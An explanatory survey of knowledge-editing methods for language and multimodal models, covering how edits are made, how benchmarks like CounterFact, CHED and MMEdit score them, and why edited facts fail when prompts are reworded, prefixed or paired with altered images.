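# Why edited facts in neural networks fail when the input changes, and training objectives that ask for invariance

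## What it means to edit a fact, and which inputs should share the new answer

Knowledge editing, or model editing, techniques change a trained neural network's answer to one factual question without retraining the whole network. Most research on them concerns large language models and, more recently, multimodal models, which take images and text together. These models go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. Retraining a large model is excessive when only one name needs fixing. An edit instead makes a small update to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or adds a small module.

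An edited model often gives the new answer for the wording or picture used in the edit, but not when someone rewords the question, puts other text in front of it or changes the picture. Whether this is a failure depends on which inputs should share the new answer, and researchers disagree about that more than one would expect from their similar formulas.

Danielle Darrieux was a French film actress, and a language model given the words "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" continues with "French", the old object. The edit is meant to make the model continue with "English", the new object. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. It comes from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built for testing edits in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The new object is deliberately false because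 a model may already give a true correction a fairly high probability before the edit, which makes success easy. A false statement starts with a low probability, so a rise is easier to credit to the edit.

### Tokens, layers and the loss

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, which many of the early experiments used, has 48. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention part and a feed-forward part, or MLP, to the hidden state. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP transforms the vector at its own position.

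In these models, the hidden state at "Darrieux" depends only on the name and the words before it. Adding a sentence before the question therefore changes that hidden state, but changing how the question ends does not.

The MLP contains two weight matrices, and many editing methods rewrite the second. The input vector to that matrix is called the key, and the output vector is called the value.

The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the desired continuation. If the desired continuation is "English", the loss is about 4.6 when its probability is 0.01 and about 0.1 when its probability is 0.9. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which a small change in each weight would raise the loss, and training moves the weights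 in the opposite direction.

### Ways of making the edit

Fine-tuning, the simplest method, runs ordinary training on the single example until "English" is likely enough. Meng and colleagues use one version that changes a single layer and stops early, and another that also keeps each weight within a fixed distance of its original value. Both can memorise the wording because they train on only one example.

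Locate-then-edit methods first choose where in the network to make the change. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, ran it again with noise added to the subject's vectors, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring one hidden state at a time to its clean value. Apart from states just before the output, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name did the most to recover the right answer, so their editing method, ROME, makes its change there. For the running example, ROME records the key at the end of "Darrieux", averaged over short random texts placed before the name, because the key depends on the preceding text. It then searches for a value that makes the model continue with "English", while a second term penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a". Finally, it uses a closed-form formula to change the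 matrix so that this key yields this value.

ROME makes one edit at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which inserts thousands of edits together and spreads each over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the model GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) derives both methods from the same objective of preserving old key-value pairs while memorising new ones. ROME requires the new key to map exactly to its new value, whereas MEMIT allows a small squared error on each new pair.

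A third approach trains a separate network to do the editing. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained one to predict the weight change for a given fact. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, learns to turn the gradient that fine-tuning would have used into a better-targeted change. Transforming the full gradient of a large matrix would take far too much computation, but the gradient from a single token is the product of two much shorter vectors, so MEND's networks only have to transform those.

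Other methods leave the original weights alone and add a memory. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which keeps the edits as text in a list. A small classifier estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers using that edit; otherwise the original model answers. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead copies the second MLP matrix of one later layer and writes the edits into the copy. For each input, it measures the distance between the copy's output and the original's, and uses the copy when that distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the smallest distance that any edit prompt produced, so a paraphrase that produces a slightly smaller distance gets the old answer.

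### Counting successes

Nearly all of this work reports the same three quantities. In their definitions, $f_\theta$ is the model before the edit and $f_{\theta'}$ is the model after it, $x_e$ is the edit prompt, and $y^*$ is the new object. $N(x_e)$ is a set of other inputs with the same meaning as $x_e$, and $U$ is a set of unrelated inputs. $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average.

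$$\text{Reliability} = \mathbb{E}_{x_e}\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\theta'}(x_e) = y^*\}$$

$$\text{Generality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in N(x_e)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\theta'}(x) = y^*\}$$

$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in U}\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x)\}$$

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) gives essentially these formulas for text. For multimodal models, *ROSE* (2026) replaces the prompt with an image-prompt pair, and its $N$ typically contains reworded prompts and transformed images.

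Suppose somebody makes four edits and tests each with two paraphrases and three unrelated questions. The model gives the new answer to all four edit prompts, so reliability is 100%. It gives the new answer to five of the eight paraphrases, so generality is 62.5%. Its answers to eleven of the twelve unrelated questions stay the same, so locality is about 92%.

The same average can result from different numbers of edits that hold on every tested wording. Those five successes could come from two edits that pass both paraphrases, one that passes a single paraphrase, and one that passes neither, or from one edit that passes both and three that pass one each. Generality is 62.5% in either case.

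Scores with the same name can also be calculated by different rules. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful when the new object is more probable than the old one. An edit from "French" to "English" therefore succeeds if "English" has probability 0.05 and "French" has 0.04, even if the model would actually output a third word. On zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, they require the new object to be the model's most probable output. Locality scores vary too. If the model gives the same wrong answer to an unrelated question before and after the edit, that answer receives full credit under the formula above but none when locality is measured by accuracy.

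### The knowledge unit

*Beyond Binary Edits* (2026), a paper on multimodal editing, gives the set behind generality a definition of its own. A knowledge unit $\mathcal{K}_i$ is a set of semantically equivalent pairs of image and text that all have one correct target $y_i^*$. For a text-only model the image drops out. An edit to the unit is robust if

$$f_{\theta'}(x) = y_i^* \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{K}_i, \qquad f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x) \ \text{ for all } x \notin \mathcal{K}_i.$$

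The second condition is slightly wider than the paper's, which covers only the other units in its knowledge base. Wang and colleagues state the same two-part goal for WISE, that the model should give the new answer for inputs within the scope of the edit and keep its original behaviour for all others.

The definition covers all equivalent inputs, but nobody can list every way of asking for Darrieux's mother language. A generality score is therefore an average over a sample, usually a tiny one, and a perfect score on two paraphrases is weak evidence of robustness. The definition also assumes that somebody has already done the hard part of judging which inputs are equivalent.

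Requiring a single target leaves out many inputs whose answers a person would expect to change with the fact. For example, "Is Danielle Darrieux a native speaker of English?" should now get "yes", which is a different target. Mitchell and colleagues define a wider scope for SERAC that includes every input whose true answer the edit affects. If an edit makes Boris Johnson prime minister of the UK, this scope includes the question of where Johnson is prime minister. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) edits by adding demonstrations to the prompt and leaves the weights frozen. It also includes answers that logically depend on the fact in its definition of generality but, as is common, measures something narrower. Its training penalty checks only whether a paraphrase gets the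 new answer.

ROME is even narrower because its edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two separate edits.

### Who decides what is equivalent

In practice, the people who build the dataset decide which inputs should share the new answer. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), a test record contains an input, the old answer and the new one, and may also contain a set of equivalent inputs. Where a dataset has no such set, nobody measures generality. For example, *LOKI* (2026) reports no generality result on SelfCheckGPT, its test for correcting hallucinations, because that dataset contains no paraphrases.

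CounterFact takes its wordings from ParaRel, a collection of hand-written templates grouped by relation. Meng and colleagues use one template for the edit and two others from the same group for the paraphrase test. All the mother-language records, including Danielle Darrieux's, therefore draw on the same set of templates. Some of the paraphrase prompts also begin with an unrelated sentence. One of Darrieux's is "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native", which the model has to complete with a language. This prompt both rewords the edited statement and adds text before it, so we can't tell from a failure which change caused it.

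Mitchell and colleagues write that the correct scope of an edit "may be unknown or ambiguous", and they use a dataset to define it, built by automatic back-translation (into another language and back) or by hand annotation. This can give odd results. One of their fact-checking edits states that only 7 of a football conference's 16 teams reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. They treat the claim that fewer than half the teams did so between 1995 and 2017 as outside the edit's scope. But that claim follows from the edit, since no more teams can have reached the Super Bowl in the shorter period, so an editor that drew the inference would be penalized.

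How far a unit extends across media is also an open question. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model edited to write that apples are blue should also draw a blue apple. They count a red apple as a failure, and most of their results are failures. Their benchmark excludes facts about native language, such as the Darrieux item, because a picture can't show them.

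Researchers also have to choose which inputs should keep their old answers. CounterFact tests locality on subjects that share the old object, which for Darrieux means other native speakers of French. Their keys tend to lie close to the edited one, so an edit is more likely to affect them than a random fact. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) separates other facts about the edited entity, such as where Darrieux was born, from unrelated abilities, such as mathematical reasoning. An edit can easily disrupt the model's recall of her birthplace without affecting its arithmetic.

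The list of prompts treated as equivalent determines which differences between inputs the model learns to ignore in training, so a wrong entry does more harm there than in a test, where it only lowers a score. For example, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" adds one word to the edit prompt, but after the edit "English" is the wrong continuation. Including that prompt in the list would train excessive invariance, where the model gives the new answer even though the meaning has changed.

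### Penalising disagreement

Training that aims at the whole unit usually starts from the ordinary editing objective. As Liu and colleagues write it, that objective is a loss on the edit plus a weighted loss for disturbing other behaviour. An invariance objective adds a term for disagreement:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} + \beta\,D\big(g(x_0), g(x_1), \dots, g(x_n)\big)$$

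Here $x_0$ is the edit prompt, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are variants that should get the same answer. The function $g$ selects what to compare, and $D$ is smallest when the outputs of $g$ are all alike. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes disagreement, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary objective. *Beyond Binary Edits* uses this form with $\lambda$ fixed at 1.

None of the terms is enough on its own. The disagreement penalty is zero for an unedited model that continues every wording with "French", and also for a model that answers "English" to every question about anybody. The edit loss rules out the first model, and the preservation loss rules out the second.

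The simplest choice for $g$ is the output. MEND uses this choice without a separate $D$. During training, it computes a weight change from one wording, then trains the editing network to lower the loss on another wording, with a penalty for changing predictions on an unrelated input. Because every wording has the same target, lowering the loss on each brings their answers closer together. De Cao and colleagues had already trained with automatically generated paraphrases for the same purpose.

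*Beyond Binary Edits* instead compares hidden states at the edited layer, which is stricter. Any internal computation that ends in "English" satisfies an output penalty, but penalizing hidden-state differences also requires the variants to have similar representations at that layer. Whether this is worth requiring depends on whether differences at that layer make edits fail, which is an empirical question.

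The penalty can also act on the key, or on whatever else decides where the edit applies. ROME takes a simple step in this direction without a penalty, by averaging over random prefixes. SERAC goes further by training a classifier to output 1 for a rephrased question paired with its edit and 0 for an out-of-scope question, so it learns to treat different wordings as one case. WISE has a loss that pushes its distance measure up for edit prompts and down for irrelevant ones, with a gap between them, and adding paraphrases to the edit prompts would make it an invariance objective. This kind of training can leave the stored answer unchanged, because it works on whether a reworded question reaches that answer.

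## Tests that reword the question or put other text before it

In the first paraphrase tests, some edits seemed to work almost as well on reworded prompts. The original CounterFact experiments only required the new object to become more probable than the old one. By that measure, 100.0% of ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded on the edit prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. Scores for some other methods fell much further, from 99.1% to 65.4% for MEND and from 99.1% to 48.7% for fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move. MEMIT later made 10,000 edits to GPT-J at once and scored 98.9% on edit prompts and 88.6% on paraphrases.

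Only 30% of zsRE's questions came with paraphrases, so De Cao and colleagues made more by translating questions into German and back. They kept only the paraphrases that their model, before any edit, answered the same way as the original question. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the model scored 96.7% on zsRE's edit questions and 89.7% on their paraphrases. *MetaKE* (2026) still uses zsRE and recommends it for testing paraphrases.

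### Scoring with the answer supplied

Many of the high scores came from a procedure called teacher forcing. In ordinary use, a model takes each token it generates as input for the next, so an early mistake carries into everything after it. Under teacher forcing, the tester appends the correct answer to the question and collects the model's prediction at every position in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name is one token. A model that gets the first name wrong is still given "Wilhelm" before it predicts the second, and "Wilhelm Conrad" before it predicts the third. If it gets those two right, it scores 67%, though it might never have produced the full name unaided.

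*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this and other scoring practices matter. The researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and used six editing methods to correct the models' wrong answers. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. Under the usual scoring, reliability averaged about 96%. They then put a task instruction before the question, let the model write until it stopped naturally, and had another language model judge the answer. Average reliability fell to 38.9% on QAEdit, 43.8% on zsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact.

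Teacher forcing accounts for less of this fall than its prominence in the paper's abstract suggests. On 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8B, switching to free generation lowered ROME's reliability only from 98.5% to 96.7% when the test prompt was identical to the edit prompt. With the task instruction in front, the same switch lowered ROME from 93.0% to 85.1% and MEMIT from 90.7% to 78.6%. The larger drop came from letting the output run past the length of the correct answer. That change alone lowered ROME from 95.4% to 47.8% and FT-M, a version of fine-tuning, from 100% to 20.2%. The edited models had often given the right answer and then kept generating text. One kept repeating Röntgen's name, and another correctly named April 1st but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

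This defect matters to anyone using the model, but it isn't the same as failing to recall the new answer, and it affects the edit prompt as much as its paraphrases. In the realistic test, ROME on Llama-3-8B scored 82.0% on zsRE's edit questions and 78.9% on the reworded ones, a difference of about three points. The difference was 12 points on QAEdit and 39 on CounterFact. Rewording therefore causes additional failures on CounterFact, but a low paraphrase score on its own can mean only that the edited model writes badly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) adopted free generation as a core measure, citing Yang and colleagues.

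### Related sentences before the prompt

In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) put one sentence in front of the unchanged edit prompt. They built their benchmark, CHED, from CounterFact. For every record, they looked up the subject, the old object and the new object in Wikidata, a public database of linked entities, and collected all entities one link away, which they call hop words. After filtering, they had 4.3 million hop words for 21,782 records.

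Common hop words did little harm. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and tested them with sentences built on words linked to the old object. Success was 90.9% with no sentence, 88.0% with the most common hop words and 72.7% with the rarest. They therefore took the ten rarest hop words for each entity and kept the five closest to it in meaning, as measured by embeddings from BERT, an older language model. This last step made little difference. In a trial on 5,000 edits, success on sentences about the old object's hop words was 69.1% with the full selection method and 71.7% with hop words picked at random.

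GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each hop word. It was instructed to lead naturally into the edit prompt without mentioning the subject or either object. For example, when an edit changes Michael Jordan from a basketball player to a soccer player, one hop word for basketball is FIBA, and its sentence describes how FIBA regulates international competitions. Park and colleagues also generated sentences that name the subject or one of the objects.

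Under their strict scoring rule, the model writes up to 50 tokens, and the edit succeeds only if the text contains the new object and not the old one. The table gives results in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. PMET, JEEP and EMMET are methods related to MEMIT. "Other subjects" is the locality test, and "general tasks" is the average over five benchmarks of ordinary ability.

| Method | No context | Sentence related to old object | Sentence naming old object | Paraphrase | Other subjects | General tasks |
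|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 73.2 | 34.7 | 47.1 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 57.6 | 36.0 | 59.7 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| JEEP | 73.5 | 56.0 | 35.9 | 51.9 | 41.0 | 45.9 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 58.3 | 36.0 | 16.6 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 90.5 | 78.0 | 80.4 | 14.7 | 7.4 |

For MEMIT, putting a sentence related to the old object before the prompt lowers the success rate about as much as a paraphrase does, and a sentence that names the old object halves it. Mistral-7B-Instruct behaves similarly, with MEMIT scoring 86.5%, 71.0% and 50.5% in the first three columns. EMMET looks the most robust, but its edits damaged the model so badly that it can barely do general tasks and often gets other subjects wrong. A high score on contexts therefore means little when read without the last two columns.

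The strict rule also counts some correct answers as failures. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actor Jalil Lespert to Dutch. The edited model completed the prompt with "Dutch", then mentioned a good understanding of French and German. That answer is consistent with the edit but fails because it contains "French". A sentence that names the old object makes such mentions more likely, so the 46.4% probably overstates how often the model contradicted the new fact.

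Results on shorter outputs support this reading. When Park and colleagues checked only the first 10 tokens in a separate analysis, MEMIT scored 86.5% after sentences related to the old object, compared with 72.7% over 50 tokens. In many of the failures, then, the old object must have appeared only after the first 10 tokens.

The same analysis includes controls to test which features of the sentence make edits less successful. Replacing each hop word with a random word raised MEMIT's success from 86.5% to 88.2%, so the relatedness of that single word accounted for less than two points. Replacing the whole sentence with a random one raised success to 92.4%.

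Whether the word was related mattered much more when the sentence came from the user. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's own. When Park and colleagues placed the sentence in the user's turn and had the model begin its reply with the edit prompt, success fell to 73.9% with the related word, compared with 85.2% for a random word and 87.4% for a random sentence. They speculate that training to satisfy users makes models attend too closely to what users write. Related words therefore matter most in the setting closest to how people use these models. The rest of the sentence hardly matters. In the 50-token test, putting the hop word alone before the prompt gave 73.2%, almost the same as the full sentence's 72.7%.

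### Long contexts and expressed doubt

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested harsher changes. They made one edit at a time to Llama-2-7B-chat, then put about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia article, with the old object removed, before the question. In other tests, they had a language model rewrite the prompt as a longer fill-in-the-blank sentence, or they replaced the subject's name with a pronoun. They counted an edit as successful if the new object appeared in the first sentence of the output. The table gives their results on CounterFact, in percent. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt along with worked examples.

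| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| CounterFact paraphrase | 74.7 | 78.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Sentence with a blank | 66.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
| Article text, then edit prompt | 55.7 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 93.2 |
| Article text, then pronoun | 21.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| Expressed doubt | 16.9 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 1.3 |

The last row comes from two prompts that challenge the edited answer. In the first, a user says the answer contradicts their understanding, insists that the right one is "something else" and tells the model to think again. In the second, the user names the old answer and claims to be sure of it. This prompt also contains the model's side of the conversation, including an apology and an admission that the user is right, and then asks for the answer again.

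These prompts are an imperfect test of invariance. A user's objection doesn't change what Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is, so the answer should stay the same. But the first prompt tells the model to give up whatever answer it has, and the second supplies the old answer and has the model concede the point. If the model changes its answer, the edit may be weak, or the model may defer to users about everything. Ma and colleagues show an unedited model keeping a true answer when questioned, but only in a single conversation. IKE's drop from 99.7% to 1.3% suggests that deference plays a part, since the new fact is in the prompt.

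They also ran a gentler version of the test, in which GPT-4 played a curious user who talked for up to five turns with a model that MEMIT had edited, asking about related matters without revealing the old or new answer. In 50 conversations about successful edits, human annotators found that the model returned to the old answer in 38% and rejected the new answer without returning to the old one in another 22%. For example, after an edit that made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, the model contradicted itself when asked about Dawkins's profession.

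Later papers adopted the two doubt prompts as a standard test. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) used them on 150 CounterFact edits. With ROME on Llama-2-7B, the model kept the new object 1.3% of the time under the first prompt and 23.3% under the second, even though only the second names the old answer. On GPT2-XL the order reversed, with 33.3% under the first and 14.0% under the second. Scialanga and colleagues note that the first prompt is repetitive and often leads models to copy the input, so its score partly reflects copying rather than doubt.

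Their own method, SAKE, kept the new object in at least 92% of cases on both models. It measures how close an input is to stored paraphrases of the edit and, if it is close enough, shifts the model's final hidden state towards the new answer. This shift overrides the user's objection, which is what a method must do to pass this test. SAKE would pass even if it also overrode inputs that gave a good reason to change the answer, because the doubt prompts include no such inputs.

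Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, ran the prompts on 120 edits and found the same pattern. On Llama-2-7B, ROME scored 3% and 41%, MEMIT 12% and 54%, and IKE 0% and 5%. Their own steering method, MEGA, scored 100% and 97%. They too used only GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B, both old models by 2026, and they say it is unclear whether their findings about how edits work inside the network hold in larger or newer models.

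Even the plain paraphrase scores differ between these papers. For ROME on CounterFact with Llama-2-7B, success on paraphrases is 42% in the realistic test of Yang and colleagues, 68% in Scialanga and colleagues, 75% in Ma and colleagues and 81% in Cao and colleagues. The papers use different samples, prompts and scoring rules, so a new method can look better or worse depending on which paper's baseline it is compared with.

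### How facts from pretraining hold up

If a model also fails to recall a fact it learned in pretraining when the question is reworded, editing isn't the cause. ParaRel, the source of CounterFact's templates, was created in 2021 to test for this problem in unedited models, but tests of editing seldom compare edited facts with pretrained ones.

The original ROME and MEMIT experiments contain a rough version of it, because they include scores for the models before any edit. Unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one on 22.2% of CounterFact's edit prompts and 24.7% of its paraphrases. On average, rewording therefore lowered the success rate for true facts by 2.5 points, close to the 3.6-point drop for ROME's edits. On zsRE, unedited GPT-J scored 26.4% on the original questions and 25.8% on the paraphrases.

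These averages can hide a lot of inconsistency, because a fact that the model recalls only in the first wording cancels out one that it recalls only in the second. The comparison is also unfair to edits. An editor changes the model until it answers the edit prompt correctly, so the score there starts near 100% and noise in the other wordings can only lower it. Nobody tuned the pretrained facts to either template. A fairer control would take facts that the unedited model gets right in one wording and count how many it also gets right in the others.

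Such a control would exclude many of the facts in these datasets. Ma and colleagues gave unedited Llama-2-7B-chat the CounterFact prompts, and it produced the true object for only 31.8% of them. Adding an instruction and worked examples raised the figure to 57.0%. Some of the rise surely comes from the examples making clear what kind of answer to give, but it still shows how much recall of a pretrained fact depends on the prompt. If the model never learned the old fact well, an edit also has less to override, which makes the datasets easier than real use.

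The CHED results include a control for the effect of added context that the paper uses less than it could. Unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces the false object that an edit would insert, with no mention of the true one, for 1.3% of prompts. This rises to 40.1% after a sentence that names the false object and to 13.0% after a sentence merely related to it. One sentence can therefore shift a pretrained fact by 39 points, while a sentence naming the true object shifts a MEMIT edit by about 45. Related sentences shift the pretrained fact by 12 points and the MEMIT edit by 18.

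The comparison between the edited and unedited models is not exact. The unedited model counts as swayed only if it leaves out the true object altogether, whereas the edited model fails if it mentions the old object even once, so the rule makes edits look more fragile. On the other hand, the unedited model may never have learned some of the true facts, which makes them easier to displace. Still, most of the apparent weakness of edits in CHED may be a general tendency of language models to follow the preceding text.

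### From a failed prompt to its cause

A well-controlled test can identify which change to the input makes an edit fail, as the random-word comparison does. Finding out what goes wrong inside the model is harder, because different faults can produce the same wrong answer. SERAC scores 1.4% on sentences with a blank because its classifier doesn't recognise the sentence as a match for the stored edit, so the original model answers. ROME has no classifier, so its failures on the same prompts must have a different cause. All four methods in that comparison started from the same Llama-2 model but have different weaknesses, so the way the original model stores facts can't explain those differences by itself.

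Ma and colleagues also found that, with ROME, the old object appeared in 2.2% of outputs for paraphrases and 26.3% of outputs when the article text came first. They conclude that editing suppresses the old memory without erasing it. This is plausible, but the model could also have inferred the old answer from the article text. A biography of Danielle Darrieux with "French" deleted would still mention many French places and film titles, and a model could infer her mother tongue from those without remembering it.

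Comparing subjects by popularity is more informative because it varies the fact while keeping the wording the same. Ma and colleagues grouped CounterFact subjects by their Wikipedia page views and by their number of Wikidata links. Success on the edit prompt stayed high in every group, but for the most popular subjects, ROME's success on paraphrases fell about 14 points below average when grouped by page views and 21 when grouped by links. This could happen if the model had learned the old facts about popular subjects better, so they interfered more with the new ones. It could also happen if fewer wordings triggered the edit for well-known names, and we can't tell from the outputs which explanation is right.

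When Ma and colleagues had the ROME-edited model replace a pronoun with the subject's name before answering, success on those prompts rose from 21.0% to 36.8%, so the missing name caused at least part of the failure. When they had it write down the knowledge the question calls for before answering, success on the doubt prompts rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. In most of those cases the new fact was still in the weights, and the user's objection had only kept the model from stating it. The same extra step lowered success on sentences with a blank from 67.0% to 41.7%, so failures on those prompts probably have a different cause.

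## Tests that change the image, the question or both

A multimodal model answers from a picture and a question together, so a tester can change the input without changing any words in the prompt. Wu, Ye and colleagues describe the usual three-part design in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026). An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A connector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the picture's vectors, followed by the question's, and passes both through the same layers. In BLIP-2, which many of these tests use, the connector is a small transformer called the Q-Former.

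Changing the picture is like changing a sentence placed before the question. It can alter the keys at every word of the prompt, even if the wording is identical. An edit to the language layers can fail because the encoder or connector represents the new picture differently, because the question has changed, or both. The edit can also tie the new answer to the words alone, so that the model gives that answer regardless of the picture.

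An edit can be too narrow, so that the model still gives the old answer for another photograph of the same thing, or too broad, so that it gives the new answer for a photograph of something else. Tests on equivalent inputs detect only edits that are too narrow. To detect edits that are too broad, tests must include inputs that resemble the edited one but need a different answer.

### The MMEdit benchmark

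*Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* by Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced MMEdit, a standard benchmark for multimodal editing. It has 2,093 test edits for answering questions about pictures and 1,000 for writing captions. Cheng and colleagues chose items that the model had handled badly, so the new answer is normally a correction, unlike the false statements in CounterFact. In one example, the model calls a barrier a ladder, and the edit corrects the mistake.

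ChatGLM, a language model, reworded the questions. In *ComprehendEdit* (2024), which follows the same procedure, "What color is the floor?" becomes "What color is the ground?", for example. ChatGLM did poorly on the very short captioning prompts, so Cheng and colleagues wrote 20 templates by hand. In one record, "a photo of" becomes "an image of". Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, generated the substitute pictures from captions of the original photographs.

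Locality also has two parts. The benchmark tests text locality with general-knowledge questions that have no picture, such as when a character returned to the television series *ER*. It tests image locality with questions about unrelated pictures, such as what brand a bottle of wine is.

*Beyond Binary Edits* reports MMEdit scores for seven existing editing methods. Fine-tuning BLIP-2 scores 100 on both reliability and generality for visual questions. For captions, it scores 100 on reliability but 0 on generality, which means the edited model reproduces the caption for the exact input but never for the altered one.

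That zero probably exaggerates the failure, because under exact matching one different word makes a whole caption wrong. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2's last language layer, only 3.5% of captions for reworded prompts matched exactly, but 52.1% of the tokens were correct. Reliability was also only 16.6% by exact match. Cheng and colleagues tuned one layer and *Beyond Binary Edits* tuned three, so the two fine-tuning baselines aren't quite the same.

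SERAC has the opposite problem. On BLIP-2 its generality is 97.3 for visual questions and 99.7 for captions, but its image locality is 3.2 and 2.6, so the edit changes the model's answers to about 97 out of 100 unrelated questions about pictures. Text locality stays at 100. We would expect these scores if almost any input with a picture triggered the stored edit, in which case the high generality means very little. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026), which introduces a method called ODEdit, reports the same collapse in SERAC's image locality.

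An editing method can achieve high generality without losing so much locality. On visual questions with BLIP-2, MEND scores 94.2 on generality and 92.4 on image locality, though its generality on captions is only 60.3.

### One edited picture, ten variants

*Beyond Binary Edits* includes a case study of a single example, altering the picture and the prompt together by graded amounts to produce ten variants whose descriptions should all mention a pizza. After an edit with WISE, the model left the pizza out of three of the ten descriptions. All ten mentioned it when the paper's own method, ASAM, was added. ASAM trains on adversarial variants and penalizes differences between their hidden states.

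One example is weak evidence. If the two methods were equally fragile and three of the twenty descriptions failed, all three failures would fall on the same method about one time in five by chance. The ten variants also belong to one edit, so they don't show how often other edits fail. And because the picture and the prompt changed together, we don't know which change caused the failures. The paper describes the failures as consistent with a fragmented representation, but many other faults would produce the same outputs.

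The pizza may not have been new to the model. The one MMEdit record that the paper prints in full is also about a pizza. Its old caption reads "a pizza with tomatoes, olives and cheese on a white plate", and its new caption describes a pizza cut into four slices. If the case study uses this record, the unedited model could already recognize the pizza, so leaving it out means that the edited model lost an ordinary ability, not that new knowledge failed to spread. Running the unedited model on the same ten variants would show whether it did.

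### Are the substitutes hard enough?

On visual question answering with BLIP-2, fine-tuning, SERAC and IKE all score above 97 on MMEdit's generality measure. Some of these high scores aren't surprising, because the test includes changes as small as replacing "a photo of" with "an image of".

The generated pictures have a different weakness. Stable Diffusion generates each one from a caption, so details the caption leaves out may not be preserved. If the question is about the color of the floor and the caption mentions only a dog and a sofa, the new picture may well have a floor of another color. The benchmark still treats the edited answer as correct, so a model could be marked wrong for reporting the color in the new picture, while a model that ignores the picture would be marked right.

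Even so, some edits fail on the substitutes. WISE scores 84.8 on the same visual questions, well below its reliability of 99. A low MMEdit score therefore suggests a real failure, but an edit that doesn't depend on the picture can still score high.

Using other photographs of the same subject doesn't necessarily make the test harder. VLKEB, a 2024 benchmark, contains edits to the identity of the person or thing in a picture. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *MMKE-Bench* that simply fine-tuning the model LLaVA on VLKEB's edits scores 99.6% for reliability, 99.4% on reworded questions and 95.5% on other images.

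Du and colleagues responded with a benchmark of 2,940 pieces of knowledge and 8,363 images. Its edits change more than names. For example, one replaces the picture of a soccer referee's offside gesture with that of a substitution gesture and moves the kick-off to the penalty spot. They test generality by repeating the question with another image of the same gesture, person or object. None of the five editing methods they tried was best on every criterion, and visual knowledge and facts about a particular user were especially hard to edit. The benchmark has no reworded questions, so it can't show whether edits fail more often when the picture changes or when the wording does.

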